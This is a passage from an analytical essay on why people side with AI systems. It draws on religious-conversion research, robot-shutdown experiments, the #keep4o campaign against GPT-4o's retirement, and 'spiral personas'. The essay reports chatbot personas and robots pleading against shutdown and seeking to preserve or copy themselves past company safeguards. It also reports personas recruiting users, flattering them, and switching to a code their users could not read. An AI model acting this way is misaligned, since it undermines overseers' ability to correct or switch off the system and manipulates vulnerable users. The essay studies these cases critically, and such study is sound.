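Lofland and Stark's real cases are odder than Nadia's. A convert they call Elmer saw himself as a young Thomas Edison, had lasted one semester at each of two colleges, and was collecting parts to build a tiny helicopter for herding cattle. But they doubt that converts had different kinds of problems from other people, and concede that many people put up with worse. Other remedies also drew people away from the group. One former soldier moved back and forth between the group's headquarters and the psychiatric ward of a veterans' hospital,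 and never decided whether the group or the hospital was right about his troubles.

Several converts grew fond of members before they agreed with the doctrine. Lester, the most intellectual of the converts, had already turned his life over to Miss Lee when he told an observer that he had "not entirely reconciled" her doctrine with his intellect. Lofland and Stark write that final conversion was "coming to accept the opinions of one's friends". Attachment to someone outside the group could also make conversion fail. A newly married student ran into a prayer meeting in tears to announce that he was leaving for his wife's sake. He still thought the message was probably true, and took months to stop believing it.

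The seventh condition mattered even for people who already believed. Miss Lee's first five American converts had professed belief for many months, but they committed themselves fully only after she moved into one couple's home, close to the others. For 11 months, the sister of another convert resisted pressure to leave her private flat. Within two months of moving in, she went from lukewarm belief to total dedication, and she later returned to Germany as a missionary.

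Converts told prospects that those who joined early would be "in on the ground floor of something big", and some people see much the same promise in helping a future AI power. But rival groups had attractive doctrines too, and Lofland and Stark think this group's only real advantage was that its members were there to befriend people. If so, which movement a person ends up in depends a good deal on chance meetings.

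### Testing the model on American Buddhists

All the cases fitted the model, but Lofland and Stark had built the model from them. In *The Lofland-Stark Conversion Model*, Snow and Phillips (1980) tested it on a different group, the American branch of Nichiren Shoshu, a Buddhist movement from Japan. Its members chanted to a sacred scroll and hoped to build a new civilisation by recruiting ever more people. Unlike the early Moonies, they did not live communally. Snow spent a year and a half in the movement as a nominal convert. He and Phillips also interviewed 15 core members and took a random sample of 504 testimonies from the movement's newspaper. They counted the 330 that had enough detail about the convert's earlier outlook, turning points and route into the movement.

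| Condition | What Snow and Phillips found | Necessary? |
|---|---|---|
| Tension | 69% recalled "spiritual" problems such as a lack of purpose, but many converts recalled no severe problems before joining | No |
| Religious outlook | 22% clearly had one | No |
| Seeking | About 22% had been seekers | No |
| Turning point | 72% mentioned an event such as losing a job, but converts usually placed the real turning point after joining | No |
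| Tie to a member | Friends or relatives recruited 82% | Yes |
| Weak outside ties | Members kept their outside ties, and some improved them | No |
| Intensive interaction | New members had constant contact with a personal guide | Yes |

The figure for tension is weak evidence for the model because Snow and Phillips had no comparison group, so they could not say that the converts had been any unhappier than their neighbours. Tension was also common in the general population. In a 1957 survey, about 41% of American adults reported marital problems, and 19% said they had at some time felt close to a nervous breakdown.

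Snow and Phillips also doubted the converts' memories. One man said he used to think he was "pretty cool" and learned only through chanting that his life had been "a dead thing". Another had considered himself a saint. Conversion gave these people a new way to interpret their lives, including their past. A young woman who already devoted every spare moment to the movement felt born again when its leader waved in her direction at a convention. Snow and Phillips concluded that conversion may produce misery and turning points as much as it results from them. The same caution should apply when people say they were lost before they found an AI companion.

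Tension may matter a little more than this suggests. In *What Have We Learned From Process Models Of Conversion?*, Greil and Rudy (1984) know of one study that measured distress at the time instead of asking people to recall it years later. It found that people at a Unification Church workshop scored lower on well-being than comparable people outside it. Greil and Rudy also suspect that Snow and Phillips defined a religious outlook too narrowly to find it. Unhappiness and prior sympathy may well make some people easier to recruit, even if many others join without them.

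The two surviving conditions, affection and intensive contact, are better supported because Snow could observe them directly. Of the 15 most active members of his local cell, strangers had recruited only two. A friend in the movement tells a newcomer about it, makes its message more believable and adds some pressure to take it seriously. Each new member then had a junior leader, who answered questions, visited them at home, helped with the chanting and took them out recruiting. The movement warned its members that a newcomer who lost this link was "likely to fall away". Snow and Phillips think conversion of any kind is highly improbable without these two conditions.

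That conclusion goes further than their sample allows. The testimonies came only from people who joined, mostly the keenest ones, so they cannot show how many others had a friend in the movement but stayed out. Greil and Rudy's comparison of ten case studies, including ones on the Moonies and the Buddhists, gives the conclusion wider support. Bonds with members mattered in eight of the ten. One exception was a study of Mormons that gave no evidence that anyone's outlook had changed. The other was a study of a UFO group that discouraged close ties between members and whose recruits already believed most of what it taught. So a person who has long been convinced that AI should be free might join others who agree without having a friend among them.

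### Recruits who already knew a member

A wider study that Snow and other colleagues published in 1980 found that most social movements recruit through existing ties. Everton, in *Networks and Religion*, reviews this and later research, and thinks the finding comes as close to a law as anything in the social sciences. The figures for three very different movements are strikingly alike:

- In Nichiren Shoshu, friends recruited 58% of the converts and relatives 24%, or 82% in all.
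- In the global Salafi jihad, the movement that includes al-Qaeda, 83% joined through some kind of social tie.
- Among Christians in rural China, 90% first met the religion through an acquaintance, relative or neighbour.

These percentages are not quite comparable, because first contact with a religion is not the same as joining it. There are also exceptions. Hare Krishna, a Hindu movement, told its members to cut all outside ties, which left them with no friends to recruit. Some researchers have found that China's illegal house churches recruit a substantial number of strangers.

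Marc Sageman concluded that anger at American policy may have enlarged the pool of possible recruits to the jihad, but that in general only those with a tie to the movement joined. This helps explain why so few people with radical opinions act on them. A poll can estimate how many people would like AI systems to be free of oversight, but it would be much less useful for predicting how many will join a group, because that also depends on whom they know.

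### Well-connected people and isolated people

*Patterns of Movement Recruitment* (König, 1999) describes an old dispute about who joins movements. One view is that movements grow out of dense networks, where people who already know each other well persuade one another to act. For example, the best predictor of who took part in Freedom Summer, a civil rights campaign in Mississippi, was friendship with other participants. The other view is that movements attract people who have free time and nobody close enough to object. The figures seem to favour the first view, but Lofland and Stark's converts had few close ties outside the group.

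König thinks each view is right about different movements. Dense networks produce the peace and environmental movements, whose members tend to be well educated and comfortably off. Poor people also have dense networks, which they need to get by, but their movements usually depend on help from a richer ally. New Age groups draw more on the lower middle class, where working hours are long and life centres on the family, so people have more reason to join if they lack a happy family to spend their evenings with. König offers these as conjectures, and the claims about class need testing.

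Greil and Rudy's comparison suggests that recruits tended to have weak outside ties, or to lose them, when the public regarded the group as deviant and joining meant giving up a job, a home or a family role. Where a group was respectable and let people carry on with their lives, outside friends didn't hinder recruitment and could become recruits themselves. The two views are also compatible, since an isolated person can still hear of a movement from a slight acquaintance, as Nadia did from Tom, and then have no one to talk her out of joining.

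If the rule holds for AI, a lawful campaign for AI rights would probably spread among friends and colleagues, and sociable people would be its best recruiters. A group secretly working against human oversight would have more use for people whose friends and relatives were unlikely to notice their involvement.

### Barker's workshops and the brainwashing dispute

In November 1978, more than 900 followers of the preacher Jim Jones died in a mass suicide and murder at Jonestown in Guyana. Many people accepted brainwashing as the explanation for why ordinary adults had gone along with it. According to the Encyclopedia of Religion and Society's *Conversion*, this theory drew on studies of Chinese communist indoctrination and of American prisoners in the Korean War. Its proponents believed that new religions used psychological techniques that young people were almost helpless to resist. Some parents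 paid "deprogrammers" to kidnap their adult children and hold them until they gave up their faith.

In *Religious Movements*, Barker (1986) reports that most of the theory's defenders were psychologists and psychiatrists, while sociologists mostly rejected it, with a few exceptions on each side. The defenders seldom studied current members. They relied on former members, especially those who had been deprogrammed, but research repeatedly found that people who left by choice were much less critical of their movements.

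*Stepping out of the ivory tower* (Barker, 2011) describes how Barker tested the theory on the Moonies by following more than a thousand people who agreed to attend a residential workshop in the London area in 1979, where the supposed brainwashing would be strongest. About 90% did not join, and most of those who did left of their own accord within two years. According to a review of Barker's book in The Spectator (1984), out of every thousand people who attended, about a hundred joined for more than a week and about forty were full-time members two years later. Those who attended had volunteered for the workshop, so the success rate among everyone the Moonies approached in the street must have been lower still.

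Barker concluded that people could resist the techniques and that the effects could be reversed. Deprogramming could backfire. Many people whose parents had them kidnapped returned to the movement more fanatical than before, though they would probably have left on their own without the intervention.

Defenders of the theory can fairly reply that a method that fails with most people may still work very well on a few. Forty people in a thousand is also a large number to give up their careers after a short course. Others argue that manipulation matters more for keeping members than for winning them, and the workshop figures provide little evidence about those who stayed. Barker's results rule out the claim that anybody exposed to the techniques would succumb, but they are consistent with the weaker claim that a skilled group can put heavy pressure on people who already find it appealing. Barker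 doubted that either total control or completely free choice could explain conversion.

The professional dispute over brainwashing went against the strong theory. In May 1987, a board of the American Psychological Association rejected the *Report of the Task Force on Deceptive and Indirect Techniques of Persuasion*, in which Singer, Goldstein and colleagues criticised cult recruitment. Lofland himself later encouraged researchers to study "how people go about converting themselves". The public was slower to give up the idea. Richardson's *A critique of brainwashing claims* cites a survey of 383 people in Nevada in which 78% believed in brainwashing and 30% thought it was required to make someone join a cult.

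A person who sides with AI may likewise have been influenced and still have made a choice. Treating all such people as victims would misjudge many of them and would not explain why most others who heard the same message were not persuaded.

### A chatbot in place of the group

All of these researchers studied people recruiting people, so applying their findings to AI is inference. The two conditions with the strongest support were a bond of affection and intensive contact, and a chatbot could supply both without any group. Suppose that Nadia never meets Tom but talks to a chatbot every evening in her new flat, grows fond of it and begins to ask its opinion of the news. If it often tells her that it deserves to be free, as some "spiral personas" have reportedly told their users, she is regularly discussing a doctrine with something she regards as a friend.

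Nadia's parents would also have less to notice. The Moonies' recruits moved house and handed over their wages, and even a Buddhist convert went out to meetings several nights a week. Nadia's routine would look the same from outside, so people who might have argued with her could miss the chance to do so.

The comparison is weaker in other ways. Tom believes in the machine and wants Nadia to believe in it too, whereas most chatbots don't try to recruit anyone. Converts with doubts had steady believers around them, but a chatbot that tends to agree with its user might agree with her doubts as well. A group can also give a new member a job and notice if she doesn't do it. Without a group, Nadia might remain a verbal convert, unless she looked for others who felt as she did or had access to a system she could help on her own.

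The tie would also be different. Miss Lee's converts loved her and came to accept her cause, but they could in principle have kept one and dropped the other. If Nadia is fond of the chatbot, she may care about its freedom even if she never accepts a theory about the future of intelligence.

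## Emotional attachment to AI systems and the defence of GPT-4o

People who are attached to an AI system may oppose shutting it down without having any view about AI in general. The best-documented case is GPT-4o, a model that OpenAI launched in May 2024 and removed from its chatbot, ChatGPT, in February 2026 despite protests from thousands of users. Some mourned it as a friend, while others complained that the company had taken away something they paid for. In experiments, some people who were asked to switch off a robot left it running when it pleaded to stay on.

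### How affection turns into opposition

Nadia's chatbot comforts her whenever she is low, and after some months she thinks of it as someone with a name and a sense of humour. When the company announces that it will retire the model, she goes online to complain, finds hundreds of people who feel they are losing the same friend, and becomes part of a campaign against the decision.

Some evidence supports each step. *The User Side of AI Model Lifecycles* (Wu, 2026) cites a study that followed 25 users of the companion app Replika for 12 weeks and found that their relationships with it generally grew through continued contact. *Please, don't kill the only model that still feels human* (Lai, 2026) quotes a user who had named a companion Rui and said, "Without the 4o, he's not Rui."

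Lai thinks this belief left users with little choice but to protest. When another companion app, Soulmate, closed, some users thought they could move their companion and tried to recreate it on another service. Others thought it existed only on that app and grieved as if someone had died. GPT-4o's defenders mostly resembled the second group. They couldn't take their friend elsewhere, so they tried to make OpenAI keep it available. This would explain why few of them posted about moving to a rival service, but Lai only read their posts and did not interview them.

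### Switching off a robot that objects

Bartneck, van der Hoek and colleagues (2007), in *Daisy, Daisy, Give me your answer do!*, had people play the puzzle game Mastermind for eight minutes with iCat, a small talking robot with a moving face. The researchers warned them that switching the robot off would erase its memory and personality forever. When participants were told to switch it off, the robot begged to stay on. All 38 people in the final analysis switched it off anyway. They took 34.5 seconds on average if the robot had been clever and agreeable, and 11.8 seconds if it had been neither. Those averages come from groups of eight and eleven people, so the true difference could be much smaller or larger.

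In *Do a robot's social skills and its objection discourage interactants from switching...* (2018), Horstmann, Bock and colleagues had 85 participants, nearly all students, spend about ten minutes planning a week and answering questions with Nao, a small humanoid robot. A voice over a loudspeaker then told them they could switch the robot off if they liked. For 43 of them, the robot cried out that it was scared and asked them not to. Thirteen of the 43 left it on, compared with one of the 42 whose robot stayed silent.

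Half the participants had met a chatty Nao robot that joked and looked forward to its birthday, and half had met a businesslike one. The chatty robot was more likeable, but people were not significantly more likely to leave it on. If attachment were the main reason people left the robot on, friendliness should have made more difference. The robot's plea to stay on seems to have mattered more. Some people who left it on said they felt sorry for it or respected its wishes, but others were curious about what it would do next or afraid of pressing something wrong.

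*Accepting a robot request contradicting a human instruction* (Őrsi, Kovács and Csukonyi, 2024) describes the experiment that comes closest to testing whether people will defy human oversight. The experimenter told 106 people to turn a robot off when they had finished working with it, but at the end the robot asked them not to. A third of them left it on. People were more likely to do this if they had positive attitudes to robots or felt tense and uncomfortable about the request. Those in a superior position to the robot refused its request more quickly.

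A third is a high rate of disobedience for so little persuasion, but when Bartneck and colleagues also gave an order and had the robot beg, nobody disobeyed. The robots, wording and tasks all differed between the studies, and any of these might explain the gap. Leaving a laboratory robot on for a few minutes also harms no one, whereas an engineer deciding whether to leave a faulty hospital agent running would have to consider the risk to patients.

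In *It was Tragic*, Oberlender and Erel (2025) studied how people describe a robot's shutdown. Forty students sorted screws for about two minutes while an industrial robot arm seemed to watch, then switched it off. For half of them, the motors cut out at once and the arm collapsed, and 17 of those 20 described this in bleak terms such as "lifeless" or "dying". For the other 20, the arm folded slowly inwards before the power went off. Only three of them used bleak terms, and most of the rest said the arm had gone to sleep or returned to its place.

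Two minutes is too short to form much of a bond, so people who speak of a machine's death are not necessarily attached to it. They may be reacting to how the shutdown looked. A gentler shutdown upset the students less, but it also made them rate the arm as more likeable, intelligent and alive. If a company designed a gentler farewell for its chatbot, users might therefore be calmer but no less fond of it.

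In all four experiments, participants interacted only briefly with an unfamiliar machine. Someone who has confided in a chatbot for a year would presumably find it harder to switch off, but none of the experiments tested that.

### Sympathy for AI that feels, fear of AI that directs itself

People might sympathise with an AI system because it seems to have feelings or because it seems to have a will of its own. In *Mental Models of Autonomy and Sentience Shape Reactions to AI*, Pauketat, Shank and colleagues (2026) separated these two reasons in four experiments with 2,702 American adults. They registered their predictions before collecting the data, which makes it harder to select favourable results afterwards.

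Participants read about Corion, a fictional office assistant. One version described Corion as autonomous. It could turn itself on at any time and had once stopped its calculations to read about wind. Another version described it as sentient. A cool breeze gave it intense pleasure, and it stayed contented for hours. Other participants read that Corion had neither quality or, in the last two experiments, both. An AI can be autonomous in this sense, directing itself, and still be subject to oversight, though an assistant that can turn itself on at any time is close to being free of it.

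Sentience and autonomy both made people more inclined to say that AI systems deserve respect and fair treatment, sentience more strongly. Autonomy also raised the fear that AI would cause harm in all three experiments that tested it, while sentience did so in only one of three. A campaigner for AI freedom would therefore probably do better to talk about AI systems' feelings than their independence.

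Each quality had only a small effect on moral concern, accounting for roughly 1% to 4% of the variation in people's answers in the two largest experiments. Sympathy and fear also did not carry over reliably into people's political views. Describing Corion as autonomous had no effect on support for banning advanced AI. Describing it as sentient raised support in one experiment, lowered it in the next and made no difference in the largest. Participants were also reacting to a short description of an imaginary assistant, and people may feel very differently about a system they know.

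Many people will resist feeling sympathy for AI. *Anti-Robot Speciesism* (De Freitas, Castelo and colleagues, 2025) reports six experiments on how people view robots that resemble humans perfectly in looks and mind. Participants still felt less comfortable with the robots than with humans, and denied them qualities such as consciousness and a soul because they were not biological. When told that the robots did hazardous work, people became less willing to accept that the robots could understand being harmed. People seem to see less of a mind in a machine when seeing one would be inconvenient. Regular users could therefore adore a chatbot that behaved exactly like a person while most of the public felt no sympathy for it.

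### From replacement to retirement

GPT-4o was ChatGPT's default model for 451 days, the longest run of any model since the original. In April 2025 OpenAI withdrew an update that had made it too flattering. On 7 August 2025 the company launched GPT-5, made it the default and removed GPT-4o for most users. During the launch demonstration, OpenAI had GPT-4o write its own eulogy.

Within hours, thousands of people posted petitions and tributes. A student told Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, that the new model was "wearing the skin of my dead friend". Within days, Altman acknowledged the complaints and OpenAI brought back GPT-4o as an optional older model.

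The dispute continued while GPT-4o was available. In late September, Nick Turley, the head of ChatGPT, confirmed that it could switch models during a sensitive or emotional conversation, regardless of which model the user had chosen. Users could lose GPT-4o when they had turned to it for comfort. In November, an OpenAI employee who posts as "roon" called GPT-4o "insufficiently aligned" and hoped it would die soon. Campaigners saw the post before it was deleted.

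On 29 January 2026 OpenAI announced that it would retire GPT-4o from ChatGPT, and it did so on 13 February. Posts under the hashtag #keep4o peaked around that date, but this time the company did not relent.

Outside developers could still build on some versions of GPT-4o. Digital Matters' *The GPT-4o Shutdown Is January 14* (2026) gives 14 January 2027 as the date when that access ends too. The campaign was still going in October 2026, according to *下架8个月，GPT-4o的拯救行动居然还在继续* (2026), a report by the Chinese technology outlet 量子位 (QbitAI). A supporter called BlueBeba had just proposed that OpenAI publish the model's weights, the numbers that make up a trained AI system. BlueBeba did not want the training data or methods, and compared the proposal to asking for a cooked dish without the recipe.

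### What the protesters wrote

Lai collected 1,482 English posts from 381 accounts that used the hashtag on X between 6 and 14 August 2025. About 27% of the posts expressed attachment to GPT-4o as a companion. About 13% expressed dependence on it as a tool, for example in a creative business, and about 6% expressed both. More than half fitted none of Lai's ten categories.

Attachment does not seem to explain why so many protesters talked about rights. Posts that mentioned a loss of choice were nearly twice as likely as others to make claims about users' rights (27.7% against 14.9%), but not significantly more likely to express grief or betrayal. About half of the 31 posts with the harshest language, which described OpenAI as forcing or imposing the change, made claims about rights. The link between the two isn't very surprising, since complaining of having no choice is close to claiming a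 right to one. Still, it suggests that part of the anger was about how OpenAI made the change, and that a longer period with both models available might have prevented some of it.

In August 2026 Wu published a much larger study, of 61,846 posts in 38 languages from 6,270 accounts between August 2025 and March 2026. Of these posts, 57,419 were clear enough to classify. The largest theme was OpenAI's response and whether users could trust it, at 15.3%, followed by experiences with GPT-4o, at 14.9%. Another 10.9% were about collective action, such as sharing petitions, and 9.7% were about user rights and the governance of AI. Only 2.3% were about alternatives to GPT-4o.

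Wu also recorded what people asked for. Just under half of the clear posts made a demand, and some made several.

| Demand | Share of posts that made a demand |
|---|---|
| OpenAI should explain itself and take responsibility | 46% |
| Restore or keep access to GPT-4o | 42% |
| Stop changing how the model behaves or switching users to another | 21% |
| Let users choose their model | 20% |
| Stop stigmatising GPT-4o's users | 13% |
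| Respect the rights and welfare of people or AI systems | 12% |
| Make transitions between models fair | 12% |
| Preserve the model for the long term or allow independent use | 4% |
| Compensate users | 1% |

These figures are provisional. Wu classified the posts using GPT-4o mini, a smaller version of GPT-4o. Wu has checked its classification of people's reasons on a sample of 200 posts, with moderate to good agreement, but has not yet checked the themes or demands in the same way. Nearly a quarter of the posts fitted no theme. Both studies cover only people who chose to post under a campaign hashtag, and each account in Wu's collection posted about ten times on average. The percentages therefore cannot show how many ChatGPT users were attached to GPT-4o.

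### Japan, English speakers and the acceptance of regulation

Attachment may be more common, or more openly expressed, in some places than in others. *The GPT-4o Shock* (Naito, 2025) compared 74 Japanese and 76 English posts from 8 and 9 August 2025 and found attachment in 78% of the Japanese posts and 38% of the English ones. The English posts contained more insults, jokes and criticism of how OpenAI ran its service.

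Naito attributes the difference to culture, on the theory that Japanese people tend to define themselves through relationships and Westerners through independence, but did not test this explanation. The two groups may have different posting habits, or different kinds of people may have joined the protest in each language.

Naito also argues that attachment makes people less willing to accept regulation. In Naito's view, once many users see a model as a companion, they will experience a safety change as an attack on a loved one, so governments and companies have limited time to act before attachment spreads. This worry is reasonable, and OpenAI's quick retreat in August fits it. But Naito counted expressions of attachment and did not ask anyone about regulation. The posts objected to a company withdrawing a model on its own initiative. Some of the same people might welcome a law requiring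 companies to give notice, and others might accept a safety rule if they understood the reason for it.

### Human allies or dissatisfied customers

The protest can be seen as an early case of an AI system gaining human allies. People who had grown attached to GPT-4o campaigned to keep it running, and for a while they succeeded. *Empathy Is Not What Changed* (Keeman and Keeman, 2026) cites a researcher's warning that a model tuned to people's emotions can lead them to oppose its retirement. This could happen without the model intending it. If people prefer warmer models, companies have a reason to build them, and the warmest models will have the most defenders.

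The defence of GPT-4o can also be seen as an ordinary consumer protest. Social media users have fought unwanted changes at Twitter, Reddit and other companies for years, and few people would say that Reddit's users were siding with the platform against its owners. ChatGPT's users also complain about much smaller losses. TechRadar's *'I'm beyond disappointed because ChatGPT means a lot to me'* reports their fury when OpenAI decided to retire some of the chatbot's voice modes. In November 2026, *OpenAI sets retirement date for GPT-5.6* (Blake, 2026) described fans of another model mourning it and calling its replacement inferior. If users object whenever OpenAI retires something popular, GPT-4o's defenders look less unusual.

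Most of the demands can be explained as consumer complaints. In nearly half of the posts that made a demand, users wanted OpenAI to explain itself or take responsibility, which treats the company as the model's rightful owner. Most campaigners who wanted access restored were asking OpenAI to keep running GPT-4o, with the same power to inspect it, correct it and switch it off as before. By that standard, they were not opposing human oversight.

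Many users valued GPT-4o as more than a tool. Of the posts that gave a reason for keeping it, 37% cited trust or a continuing relationship, the most common reason. About 29% cited users' rights, and about 28% cited the lack of an equal replacement. Some people were still campaigning eight months after the model was retired, when most dissatisfied customers would have found another product.

Many users said that the newer models had lost their empathy. Keeman and Keeman put three OpenAI models through the same 14 emotional conversations, five times each, and had an AI system score the 2,100 replies. On a ten-point scale for empathy, GPT-4o averaged 8.73 and the much newer GPT-5-mini 8.83, a difference that chance could easily explain. If the new models were just as empathetic, perhaps people missed the particular companion they knew, which would also complicate the consumer reading. But GPT-5-mini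 is one of the smaller models in its family, and not necessarily the one the protesters had used. The scoring may also have missed differences in tone that regular users would notice.

GPT-5-mini, the newer model, was better at recognising a crisis, averaging 9.20 against GPT-4o's 8.41. In a scripted conversation with a child who was self-harming, GPT-4o scored only 3.6 in the early turns, while GPT-5-mini never fell below 7.8. GPT-4o was better at avoiding unsafe advice, so neither model was safer in every respect. Even so, people who fought to keep GPT-4o were defending a system more likely to miss signs of danger, and users who felt it understood them would have had little reason to suspect this.

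Two of the demands came closer to opposing oversight, since overseeing a system includes correcting it. In a fifth of the posts with demands, users told OpenAI to stop altering the model's behaviour or to stop switching them to another model, and some of those changes were safety measures. But their reasons were mostly those of customers. In 39% of these posts they said the alternatives were not as good, and in 30% they said they preferred GPT-4o's style or the quality of its answers.

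The other demand was for OpenAI to publish the model's weights. Anyone with suitable computers could then run GPT-4o, and the company could never correct or withdraw every copy. That would permanently end OpenAI's oversight of the model, even if the campaigners only wanted to keep a friend. Requests for long-term preservation or independent use of any kind appeared in fewer than 4% of the posts with demands, and some were only for an archive or a fixed version. The campaigners asked openly and left the decision to OpenAI, which puts them among the public advocates on the ladder of support.

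The posts contain much less evidence that people were acting for GPT-4o's own sake. One in eight of the posts with demands mentioned rights and welfare, but Wu's category combines the rights of AI systems with those of users and people in general, so it cannot show how many people wanted anything for the model itself. The studies also do not show whether GPT-4o had asked its users for help, as some spiral personas reportedly do. Anyone planning to copy a model secretly would be unlikely to say so under a public hashtag.

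The defence of GPT-4o was mainly a consumer protest, but many of the consumers loved the product. Their affection made the campaign unusually persistent but gave it little control over the outcome. When OpenAI removed GPT-4o without warning in August 2025, it brought the model back within days. In February 2026, it retired the model after about two weeks' notice, despite even more posts in protest.

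## AI systems that persuade and recruit people

GPT-4o's defenders organised their own campaign, and nobody has shown that the model asked them to. But in 2025 some users met chatbot characters that said they wanted help spreading their ideas, preserving themselves or winning rights. Adele Lopez, who collected many of these cases, named the characters "spiral personas". In experiments, one short conversation with a chatbot has changed people's political opinions and persuaded them to sign petitions and give money, but eight weeks of covert hints had almost no effect. No trial appears to have tested whether an AI system can persuade people to want less oversight of AI.

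### The life of a spiral persona

In *The Rise of Parasitic AI*, Lopez (2025) investigated what chatbots were doing with users who seemed to have become psychotic. After looking through hundreds, perhaps thousands, of Reddit accounts, Lopez concluded that psychosis was the exception. More often, a user had met a chatbot character that talked mystically about spirals and had begun to work on its behalf. Lopez describes five stages and names each after a month of 2025 to make the story easier to follow, though the timing and order varied.

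1. Awakening (April). A user, nearly always of GPT-4o, reports that the chatbot has woken up. Some users began with a "seed", a prompt they had found online that was meant to produce such a character. Lopez tried a few seeds on the newer GPT-5, and about half of them worked.
2. Pairing (May). The user and the persona become a "dyad". The user introduces the persona on Reddit, usually with a long statement from it about its own consciousness. The user's old interests disappear from the account, and the persona writes most of the comments. The relationship often becomes romantic.
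3. Projects (June). The pair tests and shares new seeds. It makes "spores", files that describe one persona in enough detail to bring it back later, and sets up forums and websites. It publishes manifestos, many of them explicitly meant to reach the training data of future models. Some pairs campaign for AI rights.
4. Spiral (July). Some users stop writing and only carry messages between personas, which assure each other that they are self-aware. In one case, two personas switched to a code that their users probably could not read.
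5. Recovery (August). The activity dies down after OpenAI removes GPT-4o, and many users return to their old subjects. Others had already left, most often because the persona told too blatant a lie.

As with the Moonies whom Lofland and Stark studied, users often seem to bond with the AI before they start working for it. Lopez is most comfortable with the campaigns for AI rights, which mostly avoid deception and usually appeal to values that the user already holds. These campaigns count as public advocacy on the ladder of support. Some personas also wrote plans for replacing human civilisation, which Lopez found very silly.

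Sharing a seed does not stop anyone from inspecting a model or switching it off. Rebuilding a persona on another company's model comes closer to opposing oversight, at least if the first company has decided to get rid of the persona. According to *Persona self-replication experiment*, an essay on the same internet forum, such moves generally failed because a prompt does not reliably produce the same character on different models. OpenAI suppressed the personas, first by training its models not to support them and then through the rerouting and retirement that GPT-4o's defenders protested. In the essay's account, this worked only because OpenAI controlled the model, wanted to suppress the personas, and had no competitor offering to host them.

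### What nobody has counted

Lopez gathered the cases by hand and avoided using AI in case it sabotaged the research. Lopez had no fixed rule for choosing accounts and did not produce a total. The search could find only people who posted in public, and it yielded few transcripts of their private conversations. The cases therefore cannot show how many people met a spiral persona, how many of those ignored its requests, or what share came to harm. A user who stopped posting in August may have recovered or continued in private.

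Lopez also writes that the strongest predictors seemed to be heavy use of cannabis or psychedelics, mental illness or brain injury, and an interest in mysticism, but these are only impressions because there was no comparison group. The timing is somewhat better established. Lopez found almost no cases before January 2025 and a sudden rise at the start of April, soon after an update to GPT-4o. Pollak, Morrin and Shanahan (2026) say in *Philosophical vertigo with artificial intelligence* that several people in these communities trace their change of outlook to that spring, but that nobody has yet measured the size of the surge.

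*Characterizing Delusional Spirals through Human-LLM Chat Logs* (Moore, Anthis and colleagues, 2026) examines 391,562 messages from the chat logs of 19 people who had suffered psychological harm. An AI system labelled the messages, and its labels agreed with the researchers' own about as well as the researchers agreed with one another. The chatbots presented themselves as sentient in 21.2% of their messages, and more than 80% of their messages showed signs of flattery or excessive agreement. Conversations tended to go on much longer after either side had expressed affection or romantic interest, though this may be because people who were already absorbed were more likely to say such things.

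Two of the 19 cases are directly relevant to siding with AI. One user asked the chatbot for a text that would preserve its personality despite the company's safeguards, then pasted it into one conversation after another. Another came to believe that the AI was sentient, that OpenAI was committing genocide, and that its employees therefore had to die. This user died by suicide while messaging the chatbot. Moore and colleagues chose logs that showed delusions, and many came from members of a support group, so the percentages can't be generalized to ordinary users.

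### Friends, parasites or enemies

Lopez considers three ways to understand the personas. They might be friends, with fairly human wishes for company and continuity. They might be parasites that feed users' false beliefs and use those people to multiply. Or they might be enemies making a first, clumsy attempt at a takeover. Lopez thinks the most likely explanation is a kind of accidental parasitism, carried out through characters that mostly mean no harm.

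One reader of the essay complains that it hardly mentions what the users believe. The reader compares this to describing Christianity as an infectious text whose hosts build large halls to hear it read, without mentioning that they think it is true. The reader finds it unsurprising that people post a persona's messages if they believe a suffering mind has asked for their help, and would call this misguided altruism. Lopez replies that altruism and curiosity do move many users, but so does an inflated sense of their own importance, which the persona has encouraged. Lopez adds that the persona is still a parasite even if the user is happy.

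The reader's objection matters because someone who merely carries a message is not siding with anyone. Users who knowingly help what they take to be a friend are acting from attachment, and perhaps also from conviction, so it should be possible to reason with at least some of them. Pollak and colleagues see these users' talk of awakening and hidden truths as a characteristically human attempt to find meaning at an uncertain time, and not necessarily as a sign of illness.

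A pseudonymous blog post, *On Lopez's “The Rise of Parasitic AI”* (2026), praises the collection of cases but disputes Lopez's inferences. The AI personas often use the word "ache", apparently for their lack of any existence after a chat ends. Lopez suggests that they might share the word because they all feel something. The blogger answers that the models learned from much the same text and that users had been copying one another's prompts, so the agreement proves little. It would be stronger evidence if a model from before 2025 used similar language in reply to a neutral question.

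The blogger also rejects Lopez's argument that even a 0.01% chance of personhood, multiplied by billions of chats, could be morally equivalent to more than a million people. The blogger objects that the same reasoning could be used to defend the rights of microwave ovens. This is a fair criticism of the arithmetic, although the blogger agrees that there are specific reasons to investigate chatbots but not microwaves.

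### How a persona can spread without trying

*Persona Parasitology*, a 2026 essay, explores what would follow if the comparison with parasites were right. Its main idea is that the parasite is the pattern of text that passes between people and models, and that the persona is more like a symptom.

Suppose two chatbot characters have 1,000 users each. The first is cheerful and never mentions others of its kind. The second says it is lonely, and 50 of its users feel sorry enough for it to post the prompt that produced it. If each post leads 25 people to try the prompt, the second character gains 1,250 users and the first gains none. People also change prompts as they copy them, and the versions that move the most readers to post again become the most common. After enough rounds of copying, the surviving prompts would look designed to recruit people, even if every character had been sincere and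 no one had planned anything.

The essay concludes that a persona's good intentions don't prove that the pattern behind it is harmless. Selection might favour personas that seem to suffer, or that really do, because suffering moves people to act. This is awkward for AI welfare advocates. A persona's distress could be real and still be common mainly because it spreads well, so how common it is wouldn't show whether it is real.

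How harmful a pattern becomes to the user should depend on how it spreads. If it persists through a long private relationship, the user has to stay well enough to keep talking. If it spreads through Reddit, the user only has to keep posting. A pattern that spreads through training data requires nothing more from the user once the manifesto is online, so it can do the most damage and still spread. Spreading this way may not take much text. Pollak and colleagues mention academics who invented an eye disease and posted two obviously bogus papers about it, after which chatbots told people the disease was real.

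A reader of *Persona Parasitology* proposes a simpler explanation. Companies train models partly on what users like, and some users love vaguely spiritual nonsense, so a model could learn to produce it without any pattern spreading from person to person. The reader points out that new cases stopped forming at scale after GPT-4o was gone. Another reader objects that AI models don't evolve as animals do, because training shapes them and copying them introduces no errors.

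The second objection is right about the models but overlooks the prompts, which people do copy and change. The first objection is stronger. By Lopez's own account, GPT-4o was almost the only model that spontaneously produced spiral personas, so its training probably explains where they came from. Selection may explain which prompts people kept sharing. The essay predicted that distinct strains, each suited to a different route, would appear by about the end of 2026, but said this might take longer if few people were involved. The wave is largely over, so the prediction may never be tested fairly.

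### Petitions and donations

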